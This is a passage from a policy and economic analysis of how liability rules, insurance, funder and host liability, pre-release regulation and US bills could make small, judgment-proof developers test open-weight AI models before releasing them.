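Established firms might also use the arrangement against a competitor. If they had to pay for an open model's disasters, they would want a say in whether it was released, and some of them sell products that a free model could replace. To divide the cost, Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, the number of parameters and revenue from AI products. A free model brings in little revenue, so this formula could rate its developer as less risky than a company that sells a well-protected model of the same size.

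### Compensation funds

A public fund could pay the hospital's patients even if the collective had no insurance. Some American states have similar funds for people injured by drivers who cannot pay. But a fund that pays victims from taxes would give the collective no reason to test. A flat fee on every release would not give it a reason either, because the collective would pay the same whether or not it tested.

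The fee will encourage care only if it depends on risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), a companion paper on losses too large for private insurers, proposes that the government indemnify developers and charge each of them a compulsory fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate the risks, and their estimates would be scored by a method designed to reward honest answers. If the fee were $1 million for a tested model and $2 million for an untested one, it would have the same effect as a premium from an insurer that can check whether a model has been tested.

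A fund is still useful when insurance would make developers careless. Shavell points out that if compulsory liability insurance weakens injurers' incentives, it may be better to compensate victims through their own insurance. The collective would then still have its $1 million at risk. Compensation alone is a weak reason to involve the courts. Shavell cites a 2002 survey in which victims received only 42 per cent of what defendants paid, with much of the rest going to lawyers. A fund could pay the families sooner and more cheaply, and a separate rule could give developers a reason to test.

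### Releasing without insurance

A collective may ignore the requirement, and a court can't collect more in fines than the collective has, just as with damages. Complying costs the collective $1.5 million. If it releases the model uninsured, a court can take at most its $1 million. A collective that would gain more than $1 million from the release would therefore release the model uninsured, even if it were certain to lose everything it had.

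Most collectives probably gain much less than that, and a fine could work well for them. Suppose the authorities catch half of all uninsured releases and confiscate everything the developer owns. The collective now expects to lose about $510,000 by releasing, compared with $20,000 under ordinary liability. The one in the earlier example, which gains $100,000, would not release. The fine deters more than liability for damages does because the authorities can impose it without waiting for an unlikely disaster.

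This assumes that the authorities can find the collective and have power over it. Covenant AI has a known founder and Teutonic-I names four authors, so the authorities could have approached them. With an anonymous network they would have no one to fine or imprison, and a group based abroad might be beyond their reach. If the chance of catching an uninsured developer were only 5 per cent, the expected loss from releasing would fall to about $69,000, and the collective that gains $100,000 would go ahead.

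Other industries have dealt with this by making third parties check for insurance. Nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers without liability cover, and CSIS describes how Western governments cut Iran's oil exports from 2012 by denying its shippers that insurance. Similarly, a website that hosts models could demand proof of insurance before accepting an AI collective's weights, although the collective could still distribute them through a file-sharing network, where no one would check.

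## The view that suppliers, funders and hosts should be liable

Supporters of a fourth view would extend liability to those who supply the developer, fund it or distribute its model. The law could, for example, make a website that hosts the model pay for the harm instead of asking it to check the developer's insurance.

The idea has a history in other risky trades. New York taxi owners have long divided their fleets among companies that each own one or two cabs, so that a crash can cost them very little. LoPucki's *The Death of Liability* discusses Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman's suggestion for oil tankers, which was to make the companies that produce, own or are due to receive the oil jointly and severally liable for a spill. Splitting the business into small companies would then no longer protect anyone. LoPucki doubted that legislators would accept this, because it makes companies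 pay for things they cannot control and has no obvious stopping point.

Control over the developer matters for deterrence as well as fairness. Moving liability to another party reduces the risk only if that party has assets to lose and can influence the developer. In the running example, a party liable for the $99 million that the collective could not pay would save $0.99 million on average if the collective ran the test. That party would want the test, but might have no way to make the collective run it.

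### Makers of base models

The ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026, would make developers of the largest base models pay for harm that derivative models cause. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. The bill therefore imposes strict liability, but only for catastrophic harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The hospital attack would probably qualify only if a court accepted that it had caused such a disruption.

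The bill makes liability joint and several along what it calls the chain of development, which includes the frontier developer that trained the base model, any developer that substantially retrained it, and any that released the weights. A developer that pays the victims can recover part of the money from the others, according to how much each contributed to the harm. That right is worth little against an insolvent company. If a court attributed 80 per cent of a $100 million loss to a company with $1 million left, and the rest to a rich base-model maker, the base-model maker would end up paying $99 million.

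The bill's five-year liability for foreseeable catastrophes from released weights also covers catastrophes caused by derivative models. But its general strict liability rule has no such time limit and does not mention foreseeability. A court would have to decide whether the rule for released weights replaces the general one or adds to it.

A rich company facing this liability would have a strong reason to test its base model and make the safeguards hard to remove. It has far less influence over what other people do later. Suppose ten groups each use its weights to build a model with a 1 per cent chance of a $100 million disaster. The company would expect to pay $10 million, so it would publish the weights only if it gained more than that. Its licence could require the ten groups to test their models, but a small group that ignored the licence could afford to pay little compensation.

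The bill would also void any contract that makes someone other than a frontier developer cover a frontier developer's liability. The institute wants to stop large developers from pushing the cost onto small businesses that cannot test or fix the model. This ban is sensible when the small business has no money, but it also stops a base-model maker from charging a solvent customer for risks that the customer creates.

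The Future of Life Institute's text exempts most other parties, including hosts, computing providers, distributors, businesses that build the model into products, end users, universities, and suppliers of datasets or software components. A computing or component supplier loses the exemption if it directs or materially shapes the model's development. The bill doesn't cover passive investors and lenders either, but a funder with day-to-day authority over training or release could be liable. Victims could still sue any exempt party under other laws.

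The bill would do little about a collective like the one behind Covenant-72B. That model falls well below the bill's computing threshold, and Covenant AI's contributors trained it from scratch, so there is no richer base-model maker to sue. If a legislature lowered the threshold, victims would have a claim against the collective but would recover little money, because the bill doesn't require insurance and exempts most of the parties that could pay.

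### Funders

A funder can influence a collective early, because it can refuse to pay for the training run. Suppose a funder with $200 million finances the collective, and the law makes the funder liable for whatever the collective cannot pay. If the funder can verify testing, it will require testing as a condition of funding.

Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, describe a similar result for banks that lend to polluting firms. When a bank can observe both a firm's profits and its precautions, making the bank fully liable leads to the right amounts of care and lending.

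A funder that cannot verify testing could get the collective to test by promising a bonus if no disaster happens, but the bonus would have to be $49 million. No funder would offer that to save $0.99 million, so the funder would finance an untested model or none at all.

The table compares full liability for the remaining $99 million, no liability, and liability capped at $59 million. The gain is what the collective and the funder together receive from the release.

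| Funder's liability | Can verify: is there a test? | Can verify: it funds if the gain exceeds | Cannot verify: is there a test? | Cannot verify: it funds if the gain exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | $20,000 | No | $20,000 |
| Up to $59 million | Yes | $1.1 million | No | $1.2 million |
| Up to $99 million | Yes | $1.5 million | No | $2 million |

The cap still ensures that the test is done if someone can verify it, while blocking fewer releases that mostly benefit other people. If no one can verify the test, liability affects only which projects get money.

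Even this funder could not pay for every disaster. If the possible loss were $20 billion, it would still insist on the test, which would cut its own expected loss by $2 million. But it would finance the tested model for a gain of about $2.5 million, even though the expected harm would be $200 million.

#### How a liable lender can make a borrower less careful

Some economists worry that making funders liable could reduce care. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed that making a lender liable can cause more accidents. In the model, the lender cannot control the borrower's precautions, an accident bankrupts the borrower, and competition keeps the lender from making a profit. A liable lender therefore has to charge more to cover the damages it might owe. It can collect the extra only when no accident happens, because a bankrupt borrower has nothing left. The borrower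 then keeps less money when it avoids an accident, so it has less reason to prevent one.

The $0.5 million test is worthwhile only for a start-up with at least $50 million to lose. A start-up that would have $50.4 million left after repaying an ordinary loan would therefore run it. If the law makes its lender liable for the other $49.6 million of harm from a disaster, the lender must charge about $0.5 million more, even if it expects the start-up to test. The start-up would then have slightly less than $50 million to lose, so it would skip the test. Victims of a disaster would receive full compensation, but a disaster would be twice as likely.

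In this example, as with compulsory insurance, only developers just above the threshold change their behaviour. In Pitchford's model, care varies continuously, so any borrower that pays a higher charge takes slightly less care. The collective with $1 million already skips the test, so it cannot become less careful. The argument therefore applies mainly to start-ups and small companies, which still have enough to lose to make testing worthwhile.

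Pitchford concludes that lenders should be only partly liable. According to Boyer and Laffont, accidents in the model are least likely when total liability equals what the borrower itself could pay. Requiring owners to invest more of their own money in the firm can work equally well, although partial lender liability can get more of the lender's money to the victim.

Boyer and Laffont object that the model takes the borrower's wealth as given. A liable lender might look for a borrower rich enough to cover an accident. In AI, that could mean backing an established company instead of a collective.

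#### Who sets the terms

Pitchford's result also depends on lenders competing for borrowers. *Bargaining power and the impact of lender liability for environmental damages* (Balkenborg, 1997) considers lenders that can dictate terms. Such a lender already takes most of the project's profit, so it can absorb the cost of liability. The more it would lose in an accident, the more it gains by letting the borrower keep extra money when no accident happens, which gives the borrower a reason to be careful. Joint liability is then better than making only the borrower liable, and the best level of liability is often higher than the harm.

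Balkenborg published this argument in the *American Economic Review* in 2001 as a comment on the original article. Pitchford (2001) replied in the same issue, in a piece also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, and accepted that a creditor's bargaining power softens the perverse effect.

Open collectives have few possible funders, so a funder may well be able to dictate terms. But it would use that power to reward care only if care were cheap. It would not pay a $49 million bonus for the full test. If $15,000 of effort could cut the chance of disaster by the same one percentage point, however, a $0.5 million bonus would be enough, and the funder would gain by offering it.

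A funder can also learn from small failures. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) explains that later work found a lender can punish a borrower for a minor spill if the same carelessness makes a large one more likely. A funder of open models might hold back its last payment until outsiders had spent a month looking for dangerous abilities in the published weights. The weights would already be public, but the risk of losing the payment would have given the collective a reason to test them before release.

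### What happened when American banks were liable for polluted land

The United States has tried making lenders liable. A 1980 hazardous waste law, usually called Superfund, made the owners and operators of polluted sites strictly liable for cleaning them up. In the mid-1990s the average clean-up cost $25 million to $30 million. The law protected lenders that held a claim on the property as security, unless they took part in managing the site.

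Courts disagreed about what counted as taking part. According to Boyer and Laffont, the court in *United States v. Mirabile* (1985) treated Mellon Bank as an operator because its employees visited the site regularly and received reports from the company. Two other, less involved lenders escaped liability. The ruling gave banks a reason not to monitor their borrowers too closely.

A federal appeals court took the opposite approach in *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a decision that bound lower federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. It ruled that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in a borrower's finances that it could influence how the borrower handled waste, even if it never did. The judges expected lenders to inspect their borrowers' waste systems and charge more for risky loans.

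The rule alarmed lenders, and the Environmental Protection Agency tried to narrow it in 1992, but another court held in 1994 that the agency had no authority to do so. Congress rejected the Fleet Factors test in 1996. Since then, a lender has been liable only if it makes decisions about environmental compliance or runs the site as a manager would. It can inspect the site, write environmental conditions into the loan and advise the borrower without becoming liable.

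Bellon used the change to test the competing theories, comparing factories in those three states with factories elsewhere before and after the 1996 law. Where lenders' liability fell most, factories released 13.7 per cent more pollution on site and were 17.5 per cent more likely to break environmental rules, without producing more. The 2026 version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* finds that investment in reducing pollution fell by 14.7 per cent, and that lenders facing more liability charged more for loans, which gave firms a financial reason to clean up.

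This is the opposite of what Pitchford's model predicts, and it is the best evidence that funder liability can work. But a factory pollutes for years, and its bank can inspect it and refuse the next loan. A collective may need money only once and cannot undo a bad release. A funder that expects to pay for several models in turn is most like the bank.

### Donors and token holders

Pitchford's effect depends on the lender's charges, which leave the borrower poorer when things go well. A donor charges a collective nothing, so making the donor liable does not produce this effect. But a liable donor can stop giving, and it has less reason than a lender to accept the risk because it earns nothing from the model's success.

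Liability could discourage even the most useful gifts. In an earlier example, a foundation gave the collective $0.5 million on condition that it tested its model. If the gift also made the foundation liable for the remaining $99 million, the foundation's expected cost would rise to $1.49 million. The foundation might then decide not to pay for the test, and the collective would release the model untested. A legislature could exempt money that pays only for safety work, much as Congress let banks inspect a site without becoming liable for it.

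A donor that pays for the whole training run has a weaker claim to an exemption, because the model would not exist without the donation. Full liability does not necessarily stop a valuable project. If the donor values the $5 million of public benefit as much as its own money, it will still fund the model, since testing and expected harm come to $1.5 million.

Token holders are more like shareholders. Most of them own small amounts, can sell within seconds and have no realistic influence over a training run, so suing them would cost a lot and would not get the model tested. A few large holders may have both money and votes, as the investment firms in the Lido case allegedly did. To keep them from escaping liability by selling before a victim sues, a law could make whoever held tokens on the day of the release liable. The blockchain records which accounts held tokens that day, but not who owned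 the accounts. If the rule covered only large accounts, holders could easily avoid it by spreading their tokens over many small ones.

### When the law should make intermediaries responsible

Hosts and computing providers do not finance or manage a developer, but they can refuse to serve it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, sets four conditions for imposing liability on people who did not commit a wrong but might have prevented it. The misconduct must be serious and of a kind that ordinary penalties cannot deter. The intermediary must lack sufficient reasons of its own to prevent it. The intermediary must be able and willing to stop the wrongdoer reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. Finally, legal rules must be able to make the intermediary detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

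Dangerous releases by judgment-proof developers clearly satisfy the first condition. They probably satisfy the second as well, since a popular model attracts visitors to its host and the host does not pay for a disaster. The other two conditions are much harder to satisfy. A developer can upload its model to another site or let users share it directly.

Detection would also be expensive. Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models, hosted more than two million public ones by 2025, according to Gomes. Running a $0.5 million test on each would cost $1 trillion. Scanning each automatically for $100 would cost $200 million and might miss the dangerous ones. A host could examine only the most capable models, but it would first need a cheap way to identify them.

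Intermediaries may also prefer not to know about dangers. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) describes how financial gatekeepers can defeat liability rules with a "head-in-the-sand" approach. It discusses a proposal that would instead require gatekeepers to report problems, and would protect those that report in good faith from later lawsuits. A similar rule for AI could protect a host that reported a worrying model to a government institute, so that looking for danger would no longer increase its legal risk.

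#### Computing providers

A computing provider can act earlier than a host because it can stop a training run before finished weights exist. But when many people train a model together, each provider may see only a small part of the work, and contributors who own their processors do not need a provider. A provider also cannot easily tell which model a customer's calculations are for, or whether anyone will test that model.

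Under strict liability, a provider that earned $5,000 from one contributor would face almost $2 million in expected damages from an untested release if it were the only defendant with money. Providers would therefore turn customers away without making the model safer.

Requiring cloud providers to check their customers' identities would be cheaper. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are and report those that train large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. Identity checks would help victims find people otherwise known only by an account number. That might make a core team with some savings more careful, though the checks do not directly make a model safer.

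Gomes mentions holding computing providers liable for inadequate checks as a way to enforce export controls on AI chips. The same paper reports that one network used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. Similar buyers could use false identities to rent processors.

### The immunity of hosts

Existing law protects hosts from many of the claims that supporters of this view want victims to bring. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) calls this an anomaly among the world's legal systems, because it protects intermediaries from liability for most types of content in almost all circumstances. The immunity does not cover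 content that the service helped to create, and *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that how it applies to generative AI remains contested.

A site that only stores the weights of Covenant-72B has a strong argument for immunity, because somebody else made them. Its argument is weaker if it also runs the model for visitors. The hospital patients' families might respond that they are suing over a dangerous product, not published information. A California appeals court accepted an argument of this kind in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), which concerned an exploding laptop battery that another company had sold through Amazon. However, Amazon had stored and shipped the battery and taken the payment, while a model host gives away a file.

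In the European Union, a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, or for content it removes quickly after learning that it is illegal. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) notes that the Digital Services Act took these rules from a 2000 directive with little change. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) points out that the directive also barred governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users upload. The Act keeps that ban. A complaint about a model built to produce illegal images gives a host reason to remove it, but a complaint that nobody tested Covenant-72B might not, because publishing an untested model is not necessarily illegal.

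*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) observes that hosts' terms of service usually try to shift responsibility to contributors and users. A claim against a contributor is of little use to a victim if the contributor is a collective with $1 million.

Hugging Face has also relied on licences that forbid certain uses of a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* explains why such licences are hard to enforce. Sites have experience removing copied files when a copyright owner complains, but checking whether someone has used a model in a forbidden way is much harder. Covenant-72B's Apache licence forbids no particular use, so a host could not rely on it to remove a dangerous derivative.

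### What happened when hosts removed models

Businesses that a host relies on for income have sometimes changed its behaviour without any lawsuit. Civitai is a site for sharing models that generate images, many of them sexual. In 2025 its card payment processor objected to explicit AI-generated material. Civitai tightened its rules in April but still lost its card payments in May, and that month it banned models made to depict real people.

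Many of the models soon reappeared on Hugging Face. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 models of real people there after Civitai's ban. Hugging Face had a similar problem in 2022. It blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive message board, but people who already had copies continued to share them.

Removal may still discourage casual misuse, but the criminal who attacks the hospital needs only one copy and has a good reason to look for it. Gomes notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can see what they are doing.

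Payment companies would also have less influence over a collective than they had over Civitai, because a collective that gives its model away and pays its contributors in tokens does not need to accept cards.

### Why hosts would drop small projects first

If hosts had to pay whatever a developer could not, they would care more about the developer's wealth than about the safety of its model. A host would expect to pay nothing in damages for a tested model from a company with $100 million, because the company could pay for the disaster itself, but $0.99 million for an identical model from the collective. The host earns almost nothing from either model, so it would keep the company's and refuse the collective's.

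Harmless projects could also lose their hosts. A volunteer group that adapts a model to a minority language might bring a host only a few dollars a year, so the host would turn the model away if it needed a $1,000 legal review. A large firm could pay for the review or put the weights on its own website.

Losing some small projects is acceptable if their models are dangerous, because developers who cannot pay damages release too many dangerous models. The objection that liability would drive out small projects is strongest when hosts cannot cheaply tell dangerous models from harmless ones, which is likely with two million to sort through.

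A narrower duty would do less damage. The law could make a host liable only if it ignored a specific and credible warning, or if it published a highly capable model without any record of safety tests. Checking for a record takes little effort, and a host that had done so would owe nothing after a disaster, so it would have no more reason to refuse a poor developer than a rich one. But the host could not tell from the record whether the collective had really run the tests, so somebody else would have to verify that.

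## The view that releases should be controlled before harm occurs

Supporters of a fifth view think checking safety before release matters more than deciding who pays afterwards. They want the state to set safety requirements and stop any release that fails to meet them, much as most countries do with new medicines. A government agency could then check, before the weights became public, whether a collective had really run its tests.

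### When regulation works better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether the injurer or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

The clearest reason to regulate collectives is that they may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. A rule against releasing untested models requires the same testing from a group with $1 million as from a firm with $100 million. But a regulator can't collect a fine larger than what the group owns, so it must be able to withhold permission for a release or impose some other kind of penalty.

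According to Shavell, injurers may escape lawsuits because the harm is spread thinly over many victims, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. Harm from released weights is likely to be delayed and hard to trace, but neither problem prevents a regulator from acting before harm occurs. However, developers who are anonymous or abroad can escape regulators as well as lawsuits.

Liability usually has an advantage over rules set in advance because a firm tends to understand its own activity better than an official does. An official who writes one rule for everyone will ask too much of some firms and too little of others. Suppose the law required the $0.5 million test from the running example before every release. If every model were either harmless or as dangerous as the one in the example, the rule would be worth its cost only if at least half of them were dangerous.

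Shavell made an exception for risks that take special effort or expertise to discover, because private parties may have too little reason to investigate them. Dangerous abilities in AI models fit this description. Volunteers may not know whether their model could help someone attack a hospital, while an agency can employ specialists and use what it learns from one model to test the next. The collective may also have no better access to the model than an agency. Every contributor to Covenant-72B trained a copy of it, so an agency with the right processors could have joined the run and tested the model as it improved.

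Liability is cheaper to administer than reviewing releases in advance, since courts get involved only after something has gone wrong. If each release has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a regulator must review fifty releases for every one that would have led to a lawsuit. A cheap way to identify dangerous models would make review much less expensive. Suppose ten models in a hundred are dangerous. Fully testing all hundred would cost $50 million and reduce expected harm by $10 million. A $20,000 check on each, followed by the full test for the ten it flagged, would achieve the same reduction for $7 million, provided the check made no mistakes.

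Governments can also use liability and regulation together. In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that a regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the most dangerous injurers do more than the minimum. That reasoning does not apply to a collective with almost nothing to lose, because it will do only what the regulator requires. A standard set lower in the expectation that lawsuits will prompt extra care would be too low for it.

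### Three bills before Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous frontier models (the most advanced AI models). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). An earlier Senate draft combined a power to block models with a duty of care for AI firms, but would have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these proposals has become law.

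#### The SAFE AI Act

The strictest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A government testing centre could also limit how fast a developer's models improved, or what resources went into them.

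Placing evaluators inside a developer is hard when the developer is a collective with no offices, although an evaluator could join an open training run. The draft's timetable also suits open weights poorly. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. An emergency order could keep a group's weights from being released only if officials acted before the group published them.

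The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As with the CLAIM Act, it is doubtful whether this would help the hospital's patients, because the criminal intended the attack.

#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, as part of what a news release carried by Targeted News Service calls a "Major AI Safety Package". The act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations rather than government staff would check the models. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress should require independent monitors at all AI companies.

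A licence suits open weights better than an emergency order because the decision must come before release, when refusal can still make a difference. A collective would need a licence only if its model was sufficiently advanced.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, covers open weights in more detail. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deploying a model to include making it available to others for copying and modification, which clearly covers publishing weights. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification. A company that first sold access to its model and later published the weights could therefore have to issue a second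 public report on the model's risks.

The duties in the July text increase with a developer's size.

| Type of developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above a computing threshold | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the government |
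| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Also have a licensed outside organisation assess its safety measures, with a report at least every six months |

These tiers are almost the reverse of what Shavell's argument about inability to pay implies. The richest developers, which already have the most to lose in court, would face the closest supervision, while a collective would face the least. Size is a reasonable guide to which developers have the most capable models, and small groups could not afford the heavier duties. But even a collective that trained a model above the computing threshold would only have to publish its report and disclose incidents. The report must cover any risk assessments made under the developer's risk plan, but only large developers need a plan, so a collective could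 apparently comply by reporting that it had made no such assessments.

The registration rule has a similar gap. Large developers would have to name their main owners and give the government three points of contact. This information would be most useful for a group known only by its account numbers, but such a group would not have to register.

An earlier federal draft excluded small groups by counting a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A collective that gives its model away might never earn that much, however dangerous the model became.

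#### Other definitions in Congress

A July bill (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) defines frontier models by what they can do. It covers a model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public safety, or that "could be modified" to do so. This definition suits open-weight models much better than a revenue test does. A collective could not avoid it by adding safeguards that someone else could remove after release.

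Some older bills explicitly covered open releases. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024) counted releasing an open-source frontier model as deploying it. A 2025 bill would have banned deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer complied with a federal evaluation programme. Developers would have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A collective with a core team could do this fairly easily, since its weights are about to become public anyway.

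### The White House exemption

The Trump administration has treated open models more leniently. In June 2026 it set up voluntary federal reviews, which Roll Call described in *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House's August framework exempted American open models from testing before release.

By December, Hashim and colleagues thought the administration's approach was so close to licensing that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise it. If the August exemption still applies, a company that keeps its weights private faces something like an approval process, but an American group that publishes a similar model does not.

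The exemption could help American developers compete with Chinese ones, whose open models are popular and face no American approval process. But it exempts the models that most need testing before release to prevent accidents, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

### Whether an approval process would end open releases

Critics of requiring approval often object that officials would rarely allow an open release. An official who allows a model that later causes a disaster will face public blame, while few people will notice the benefits lost when an official refuses one. Officials would be more tempted to refuse open-weight models because the weights cannot be recalled after release.

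An overly cautious agency could block releases that do more good than harm. If it refused every model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100 million disaster, it would block the tested release in the earlier example, which had a net benefit of $3.5 million.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act did not address this objection when they announced their outline, or explain how an evaluator should judge a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the emergency power is reserved for a "serious and immediate danger", and Representative Celeste Maloy argues that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. These statements suggest the sponsors do not want to block ordinary releases.

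The July FRONTIER text would partly address this by requiring the outside organisations that assess very large developers to consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would count the benefits to users, but the standard is too weak. Untested, the model in the example would cause $2 million of expected harm and bring $5 million of benefits, so it could pass even though a $0.5 million test would save $1 million. Under a better standard, assessors would also consider whether the developer had taken every precaution worth its cost.

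Congress could also let a release go ahead unless the agency objected in time. American merger law works roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually 30 days, and officials who want to block the deal must go to court. A similar rule for open weights would make refusing a release more work for the agency than allowing it. The rule would suit a collective that cannot afford a long application, but an overworked agency might miss a dangerous model.

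American developers might also challenge an approval process on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over a rule requiring a licence to publish encryption software online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Courts may give model weights less protection than source code, because programmers read and discuss code, while weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way.

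### Penalties that do not depend on wealth

The July FRONTIER text sets fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The maximum fine for one day would exhaust the assets of the collective in the running example, so it would lose no more money by continuing the violation. The government therefore needs non-monetary penalties.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A person who disobeys one can be jailed for contempt of court, so an injunction can influence someone with no assets. The July text would let the Attorney General seek injunctions as well as fines. Courts can issue them even against a group with no legal form, as one did when it ordered Ooki DAO to shut down its website. But the government has to learn about a planned release and persuade a judge before it happens. Open training runs give the government a chance to do so because they recruit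 contributors publicly and can take months.

A court or regulator could also ban people from working on advanced models, much as financial regulators ban some people from running companies. Suppose a ban would cost a lead developer $1.5 million in future earnings. The developer would lose that money even if bankruptcy prevented victims from collecting it. If the regulator caught half of those who skipped a required test, the expected loss from skipping it would be $750,000, more than the test costs. A ban would do much less to deter a contributor who works under a pseudonym or trains models as a hobby.

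Prison is a threat even to people with no savings or career to protect. Its effect depends heavily on what the law punishes. Suppose a founder considers a prison sentence as bad as losing $5 million. If the founder goes to prison only when an untested model causes a disaster, the 2 per cent chance of that is equivalent to losing $100,000, too little to justify the $0.5 million test. If publishing an untested model is itself a crime and the authorities catch half of those who do it, the threat is equivalent to losing $2.5 million.

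Such a law would also be easier to apply. Prosecutors would only have to show that the founder knowingly published the model without the required test, not that the model caused a disaster. Someone who rented out processors might not know whether anyone had tested the model, so they would usually have a good defence. But a harsh penalty can also frighten people whose models are harmless, especially if they cannot tell whether the law covers them.

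#### The prosecution of Roman Storm

The closest test of criminal liability for open-source developers comes from cryptocurrency. Roman Storm helped create Tornado Cash, a set of programs that pooled deposits from many people so that outsiders could not easily tell who withdrew which money. The programs ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and in 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the central programs. North Korean hackers were among those who used Tornado Cash to hide stolen funds.

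American prosecutors charged Storm in 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted him on the money-transmitting charge, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, but could not agree on the other two charges. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors sought a retrial on the two unresolved charges.

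The conviction shows that giving up control of a program does not necessarily protect its developers. But it is a weak precedent for punishing a careless AI release. Prosecutors relied on a law against transmitting money that the defendant knows is connected with crime, and they stressed that Storm and his partners ran a website for the service and profited from its use. A developer that publishes weights and has no further involvement is less connected to later crimes, and one that never tested its model may not know what the model can do. No comparable federal law makes it a crime to publish an untested model.

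The government has also become more cautious about such cases. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. He also indicated that the department would not bring new charges of this kind against developers of truly decentralised software who never controlled users' money. An AI law with criminal penalties would have to specify what a developer must do before release, so that prosecutors would not have to infer bad intent from publication.

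### Private certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House that year, proposes relying on rewards instead of punishment. The government would license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

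Several certifiers could compete and revise their standards faster than a legislature can. The July FRONTIER text includes part of this idea. It would license private organisations to assess developers, but very large developers would have to hire one.

Ball's reward is valuable to a developer with money. Under strict liability, a developer with $100 million would spend $0.5 million on the test and still expect to pay $1 million in damages. Certification would spare the developer that $1 million if the harm came from misuse, so the developer would be willing to pay a certifier's fee.

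The collective with $1 million expects to lose only $20,000 in court if it releases the model untested, so protection from lawsuits is worth at most $20,000 to it, a small fraction of the cost of the test. Courts might also hold members personally liable, but even if ten members each had $400,000 that creditors could take, protecting all of them would be worth only another $80,000. The collective would still do better by skipping both the test and the certificate.

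A certificate might still help the collective find a host or win a grant. A host that cannot judge whether a model's safety record is genuine could ask for a certificate, and so could a foundation that wants proof before it pays a grant. The collective would then seek certification for these benefits, not to avoid lawsuits. Congress could create such certificates without protecting anyone from tort claims.

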